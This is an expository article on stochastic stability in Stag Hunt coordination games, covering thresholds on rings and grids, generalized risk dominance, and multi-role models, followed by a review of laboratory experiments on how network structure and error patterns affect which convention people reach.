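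With logit errors, the size of the losses and the number of people matter too. Suppose a Hare player always earns 1, and a Stag player earns 4 with two Stag partners, 0.9 with one and nothing with none. The first person to leave the Stag convention loses 3, after which Hare spreads without further losses. The first person to leave the Hare convention loses 1, and each of the next people at the border loses only 0.1, so the losses on a ring of N people add up to 1 + 0.1(N − 2). This total is less than 3 when the ring has fewer than 22 people, so Stag is stable on those rings and Hare is stable on rings with more than 22.

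In this example, space does change the outcome, even with the same payoffs and best replies. In a large population, uniform matching selects Stag under both uniform and logit errors. The triangular grid also selects Stag under logit errors. The large ring selects Hare because Hare's small advantage at the border applies to one person after another, while the large gain from three people hunting together matters only once.

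The table shows how much each hunter's share must be worth for Stag to be stable, if catching a stag takes all three hunters and a hare is worth 1.

| How people meet and revise | Errors | Stag is stable if a share is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups, imitation after one game | uniform | 1, in a large enough population |
| Random groups, best reply to average payoffs | uniform | 4 |
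| Random groups, best reply to average payoffs | logit | 3 |
| Triangular grid, best reply | logit | 3 |
| Ring of 100 people, best reply | logit | 51 |
| Ring of 100 people, best reply | uniform | no value is enough |

The ring's high thresholds depend on which games count toward each person's payoff. If people earned payoffs from all three games in which their choice matters, the ring would have a potential function too, and the logit threshold would again be 3.

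They also depend on best replies. The earlier result for a large ring showed that a share worth more than 2 is enough under death-birth updating. Van Cleve and Lehmann (2013) found a similar effect in a genetic model in *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations*. When offspring stay close to their parents, group members can be related enough for natural selection to favour the payoff-dominant strategy even if it is not risk-dominant. This remained true as groups became very large.

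### Risk dominance for more than two players

The thresholds differ so much because, with three players, it is no longer obvious what makes a strategy risk-dominant. One possible criterion is which strategy does better when each of the other players is equally likely to choose either one. This criterion gives the right answer for uniform matching and uniform errors, but not for the ring.

Pęski proposed two generalizations of risk dominance for games with any number of players and strategies. The ordinal version depends only on which strategy is the better reply, and guarantees stability with uniform errors. The cardinal version also depends on how much better it is, and guarantees stability under a class of payoff-dependent errors that includes logit errors. According to Nax and Newton, the best-known result in the literature on long-run outcomes in population games is the emergence of equilibria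 that are risk-dominant in this general sense.

The proof that Hare is stable on every network of pairs, which uses two copies of a population, also shows what stability requires in a three-player game. Hare passes the cardinal test if its payoff advantages in any two situations add up to at least zero whenever each of the other players plays Hare in at least one of the two.

There are two combinations to check. If both others play Stag in one situation, they must both play Hare in the other, and Hare's advantages add up to c − a. If one other plays Stag in the first situation and the remaining player does so in the second, the sum is 2b. Hare therefore passes if c is at least as large as a and b is not negative. (If the others play Hare more often than the test requires, Hare's position is no worse.)

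In the original hunt, a, b and c are all 1, so Hare passes. These sums can be added over any number of games, so Hare is stable under best replies on every network made of such groups, with either uniform or logit errors. If a share is worth more than 2, a is greater than c and Hare fails the cardinal test. The outcome may then depend on the network, as in the table.

On the ring, the ordinal test is easier for Hare to pass because it requires only that Hare be the better reply in at least one of the two situations. Each person plays one game, so a positive b is enough, and even a very valuable stag makes no difference with uniform errors. When people play many games at once, the better reply depends on the sum of their payoffs, so a valuable stag can make Hare fail this test too.

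### When each player has a role

A group may also need one person of each kind, such as a buyer, a seller and a lender. This restricts who can meet whom and can make both conventions stable where Kim's single-population model selects only one.

In *Multiple Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, Maruta and Okada (2006) studied this using Young's sampling model, where each role has its own player and everyone responds to a random sample of recent periods. Suppose four people each choose plan A or plan B. Each earns 3 if all choose A, 2 if all choose B, and nothing otherwise.

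Suppose everyone has been choosing A, and each player samples 30 periods. If the person in one role chooses B by mistake 30 times in a row, the others may sample only periods in which exactly one person chose B. Neither A nor B would have earned them anything in those periods, so they are indifferent and may all switch to B. Thirty errors are also enough to move the group away from B.

Several people could also err in the same period. If all three others chose B in 18 of the 30 periods, B would be as good as A, but this would take 54 errors. Moving from B to A in this way would take 36. Moving in either direction therefore takes at least 30 errors, so both conventions are stable, although everyone prefers A.

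In Kim's model, everyone comes from the same population, so the other members of a group may all dissent or all follow the convention. In a large population, it takes errors by about 53 per cent of people to leave A and about 47 per cent to leave B, so only A is stable. Maruta and Okada say the results differ because nobody in a single population can be sure of meeting exactly one dissenter. With separate roles, people can be sure of this when everyone in one role dissents and everyone else conforms.

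The range of payoffs for which both conventions are stable grows with the size of the group. In a unanimity game where all n players receive the same payoff, both conventions are stable whenever neither one's payoff is more than n − 2 times the other's. With four players, one payoff can therefore be up to twice the other, and with ten players, up to eight times. With three players, both conventions are stable only if their payoffs are equal.

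Both conventions can also be stable when a plan needs less than unanimous support. Suppose a plan needs at least m votes out of n, where m is more than half, and only those who vote for it benefit. Maruta and Okada found that, in the games they could solve, both conventions can be stable for a range of payoffs if and only if m is greater than (n + 3)/2. In a committee of seven, this requires a threshold of six or seven votes. If the threshold is six and the committee splits four to three, everyone is indifferent because no one can get either plan adopted by changing their own vote.

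A very small reward for partial agreement can break such a tie. Maruta and Okada (2009), in *Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games with Multiple Populations*, explain this by distinguishing the size of a basin of attraction from its depth, or how much people lose by departing from the convention. Suppose four people earn 10 each if they all choose A and 11 each if they all choose B. If only two or three choose A, they earn 0.01 each, but if only two or three choose B, they earn nothing.

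If one person keeps choosing A in the B convention, A becomes slightly better than B for the others, and it stays slightly better for them if one person keeps choosing B in the A convention. With samples of 30 periods, leaving the B convention takes 30 errors and leaving the A convention takes at least 31, so A is stable even though B has the higher payoff. In a large single population, the reward of 0.01 is too small to matter, and B is stable.

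## What do experiments show?

If people give best replies and make occasional errors, Hare should win in the long run on every fixed network of pairs. Experimenters have looked for signs of this by paying volunteers to play the same game in different arrangements. In most of these experiments, more people ended up playing Stag than Hare.

### Groups, rings and lattices

Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus ran the first such experiment, which they described in *Coordination and local interaction* (1998). Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, added four more versions. All six used these payoffs:

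| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 90 | 10 |
| **Hare** | 60 | 80 |

Hare is the better reply when more than 30 per cent of a person's neighbours play it, compared with 40 per cent in the running example. Students at the University of Karlsruhe played for 20 rounds, choosing one strategy each round to use against all their neighbours. In two versions, they earned the lowest of their payoffs against each neighbour, and in the other four they earned the average. After each round, they learned how many neighbours had chosen each strategy. Those on a ring or lattice knew that their neighbours had other neighbours, but not how the network was arranged or how many people were in it.

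Eight populations played each version. The last two columns give the number that reached each convention at least once.

| Who plays whom | Payoff | Stag in round 1 | Stag in all rounds | Reached Stag | Reached Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 3 | lowest | 71% | 85% | 7 | 2 |
| Ring of 8, two neighbours | lowest | 53% | 25% | 1 | 8 |
| Group of 3 | average | 75% | 88% | 8 | 1 |
| Ring of 8, two neighbours | average | 69% | 72% | 5 | 2 |
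| Ring of 16, four neighbours | average | 53% | 66% | 4 | 1 |
| Lattice of 16, four neighbours | average | 49% | 39% | 1 | 5 |

When only the lowest payoff counted, people on the ring played Stag much less often than people in groups of three. All eight rings reached the Hare convention at some point. According to the paper's results section, four of them ended there, although its introduction says that all eight did. When the average payoff counted, the difference between rings and groups was smaller and not statistically significant. One Hare neighbour cuts a Stag player's payoff to 10 under the lowest-payoff rule but only to 50 under the average rule.

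The rings had eight people and the groups had three, so part of the difference in their results may come from the number of people who had to agree.

The best-reply model selects Hare in all six versions, including the groups of three. If one member of a group playing Stag switches to Hare, half the neighbours of each remaining member now play Hare, so both remaining members prefer to switch too. One error is therefore enough to move the group from Stag to Hare, while the reverse takes two. Yet nearly all the groups quickly settled on Stag.

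The ring and the lattice with four neighbours make a cleaner comparison, because both had 16 people who received identical instructions. People on the lattice played Stag significantly less often. Berninghaus and colleagues attributed this to people changing their choices more often on the lattice, in 14.1 per cent of decisions compared with 10.9 per cent on the ring. People who had seen more changes among their neighbours were more likely to choose Hare.

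To check whether the network could cause the extra changes, the researchers simulated a million games on each network, using the same decision rule for both. The simulated players changed strategy 50 per cent of the time on the lattice and 27 per cent on the ring. Some of a person's neighbours on the ring are also neighbours of each other, whereas none are on this lattice. The lattice seems to have made play less settled, and people responded by choosing the safer strategy.

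### Neighbours or random partners

Boun My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Structure d’interactions et problème de coordination*, compared two arrangements, each with a population of eight. In each of 50 periods, people played one partner, who could be anyone in the population in one arrangement and either of their two neighbours on a ring in the other. The players knew which arrangement they were in.

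The experiment used three sets of payoffs, with four populations for each combination of payoffs and arrangement. In all three sets, a Stag player earned nothing against a Hare player. In the table, a population has reached a convention if at least seven of its eight members played it in the last period.

| Stag against Stag | Hare against Stag | Hare against Hare | Stag share needed | Random partners | Ring |
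|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 55% | 4 Stag | 4 Stag |
| 50 | 30 | 40 | 67% | 3 Stag, 1 Hare | 2 Stag, 2 Hare |
| 45 | 35 | 40 | 80% | 2 Stag, 2 Hare | 3 Hare, 1 divided |

Nine of the 12 populations with random partners ended at Stag, compared with six of the 12 rings. The difference is in the same direction as in the Karlsruhe results, but with so few populations it could be due to chance.

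With random partners, all 12 populations ended in the basin of attraction where they had begun. The rings fit the best-reply model less well. Under all three sets of payoffs, Hare is the better reply to one Stag neighbour and one Hare neighbour, so a single Hare player should be able to convert the whole ring. But in two rings that began with seven Stag players and one Hare player, everyone was playing Stag at the end.

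The payoffs affected choices on the ring, although they also should have made no difference. Among pairs who chose the same strategy, Stag was significantly more common when it needed a 55 per cent share than when it needed 80 per cent.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Global versus local interaction in coordination games*, Boun My and colleagues wrote that their results "contrast sharply" with those of Keser and colleagues. The payoff rule probably explains much of the difference. Keser and colleagues counted only the lowest payoff. When Berninghaus and colleagues used averages instead, most choices on the ring of eight were also Stag.

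### More realistic networks

Social networks are less regular than rings and often contain close-knit groups, with a few links between distant people. Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, compared a ring-like local network, a random network and a small-world network. Each had 18 people with an average of four neighbours, and play lasted about 80 periods. The game was equivalent to one in which Stag earns 5 against Stag and 1 against Hare, while Hare earns 4 against Stag and 3 against Hare.

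Cassar found that people tended to coordinate on Stag on all three networks and chose it significantly more often on the small-world network. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, question how much can be concluded from this difference, which was small and came from only ten runs across the three kinds of network.

Antonioni and colleagues used the equivalent game with 20 people, each of whom had five neighbours. The "cliquish" networks had four groups of five, with each person linked to everyone else in their group and to one outsider, while the other networks had random links. Four sets of volunteers each played 30 periods on two networks of each kind.

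About 85 per cent of people chose Stag at the start, and soon nearly everyone did. The results did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network. In four of the eight cliquish runs, all the groups settled on Stag. In two others, some groups settled on Stag and others on Hare, and in the last two some groups never settled.

When Antonioni and colleagues simulated players who always gave best replies, Stag was about 31 per cent less common on the random network than on the cliquish one. The gap disappeared when the simulated players instead responded to their neighbours as the volunteers had. The volunteers' behaviour therefore explains why the shape of the network made so little difference.

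Frey, Corten and Buskens, in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, also found that network structure didn't affect how often people reached Stag, but their networks had only six people. *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, which reviews these experiments, points out that the more experienced participants converged on Stag so quickly that any network effect would have been hard to detect.

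Network shape had a clearer effect in an online experiment by Centola and Baronchelli (2015), *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*. In each round, two people saw the same picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched. Different names survived in different parts of the network when people could meet only a few fixed neighbours, but the whole population came to use one name when anyone could meet anyone.

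No name in that game was safer or more valuable than another, so no convention was risk-dominant or payoff-dominant. The experiment shows how the pattern of meetings affects whether a population agrees on a name, but not whether the pattern affects the choice between Stag and Hare.

### Do people give best replies?

Imitating the most successful players can't explain why Stag was so common in these two experiments, even though copying successful neighbours can lead to Stag where best replies lead to Hare. Antonioni and colleagues did not show people their neighbours' payoffs, and Boun My and colleagues did not show them the payoffs in the population as a whole.

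Boun My and colleagues found that 86 per cent of choices with random partners, and 81 per cent on the ring, were best replies to what others had done in the previous period. They suggest that people with only two neighbours may have kept playing Stag to persuade those neighbours to join them.

The exceptions matter most when a person's neighbours are evenly split, because contagion depends on people choosing Hare in that case. In the Karlsruhe experiment with averaged payoffs, people on the ring of eight chose Hare only 47 per cent of the time when one neighbour had played each strategy. The share was 30 per cent in the groups of three and 58 per cent on the lattice.

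Habit also played a part. People on that ring with one neighbour playing Stag and one playing Hare all had the same best reply, but 82 per cent of those who had just played Hare chose it again, while only 20 per cent of those who had just played Stag switched to Hare.

Best replies became more common with time. People on the ring of eight who had one neighbour of each kind chose Hare 40 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and 60 per cent in the last ten. Berninghaus and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have expected others to play Stag until they learned otherwise, or they may have accepted lower payoffs early on to try to bring about the better convention for the remaining rounds. The standard models leave out this last motive.

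Antonioni and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that everyone follows a strict best-reply rule. People became gradually more likely to choose Stag as the share of their neighbours playing Stag rose. With the experiment's payoffs, someone following the rule would switch from never playing Stag to always playing it when that share passed two thirds.

### Are costly errors rarer?

To measure errors more closely, *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) had 12 populations of 20 people play 200 rounds each. Everyone played everyone else and earned the average payoff. The game had two conventions, and each population contained two groups that preferred different ones. In one version, 11 people earned 57 for matching on the first action and 43 for matching on the second, while the other nine earned 33 and 67.

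More than 92 per cent of choices were best replies to the previous round. The overall error rate was 7.6 per cent and fell as play went on, but the errors fit neither of the standard models.

People erred much more often when the best reply went against their own group's preference, so errors weren't uniform. In the version with groups of 11 and nine, when the best reply was the first action, the group that preferred it erred 2 per cent of the time and the other group 21 per cent. Errors also came in runs. People in this version erred 53 per cent of the time after an error and 3 per cent of the time after a best reply. Some participants said afterwards that they had departed from the best reply to show they were unhappy with the current convention. This resembles the intentional errors in the model of Hwang and colleagues.

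Under logit errors, people should err less often when the best reply has a higher payoff and more often when the alternative does. Lim and Neary did not find both effects in any of the 12 populations. They conclude that errors depend on the best reply's payoff but not on the alternative's, though even the effect of the best reply's payoff was clear in only one of the three versions of the game.

By contrast, in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) found that 96 per cent of decisions in their network experiment were best replies, and that errors were less frequent when they cost more. They found little evidence that errors came in runs or were concentrated in parts of the network, although some people erred more than others.

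The two experiments gave people different information. According to Lim and Neary, Mäs and Nax did not tell participants what the network looked like or what others earned. People who don't know that others prefer a different convention have less reason to use an error as a protest. Lim and Neary also note that their design had many more payoff levels, which makes it easier to see how errors vary with the payoff lost by making them.

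This disagreement doesn't affect the prediction for Stag and Hare in pairs, since both uniform and logit errors favour Hare, but it can matter in other games. In Lim and Neary's third version, where 15 people preferred one convention and five preferred the other, uniform errors select the majority's convention and logit errors select the minority's. The populations settled on the majority's convention. In all three versions, they settled on the convention that uniform errors select, even though their errors weren't uniform.

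Error rates may also depend on what other games people have been playing. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that people coordinated more often when the payoffs they saw during the experiment varied less. Their explanation is that people have limited attention and can give each payoff more of it when the range is narrow. They attribute nearly half of the variation in behaviour to noise caused by this limit. If they are right, an error rate measured in one experiment may not apply in another, even for a game with the same payoffs.

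### What can a short experiment test?

Lim and Neary say that no experiment can test stochastic stability, because it requires an unlimited period. Experimenters can observe people for a few hundred rounds at most, with whatever error rate those people have.

How much we can learn from a short experiment depends on how many errors a transition needs. Suppose each of eight people errs 5 per cent of the time, a rate between those measured by Mäs and Nax and by Lim and Neary. With random partners and the first set of payoffs used by Boun My and colleagues, at least four people have to err in the same period to leave Stag. This happens about once in 2,700 periods, so all four populations staying at Stag for 50 periods is no evidence against the model.

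On the ring, one error is enough to start a shift to Hare, and someone errs in about one period in three. Boun My and colleagues calculated that the rings should usually have reached Hare within 50 periods, even at very low error rates, but half of them ended at Stag. The length of the experiment can't explain this, so the result counts against the assumption that people play short-sighted best replies and err at random.

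Longer experiments would allow more time for rare transitions, but they would also give people more reason to look ahead. Berninghaus and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart in which groups that played more rounds were more likely to coordinate on Stag. A player who expects many more rounds with the same neighbours can accept losses in a few rounds while waiting for them to switch.
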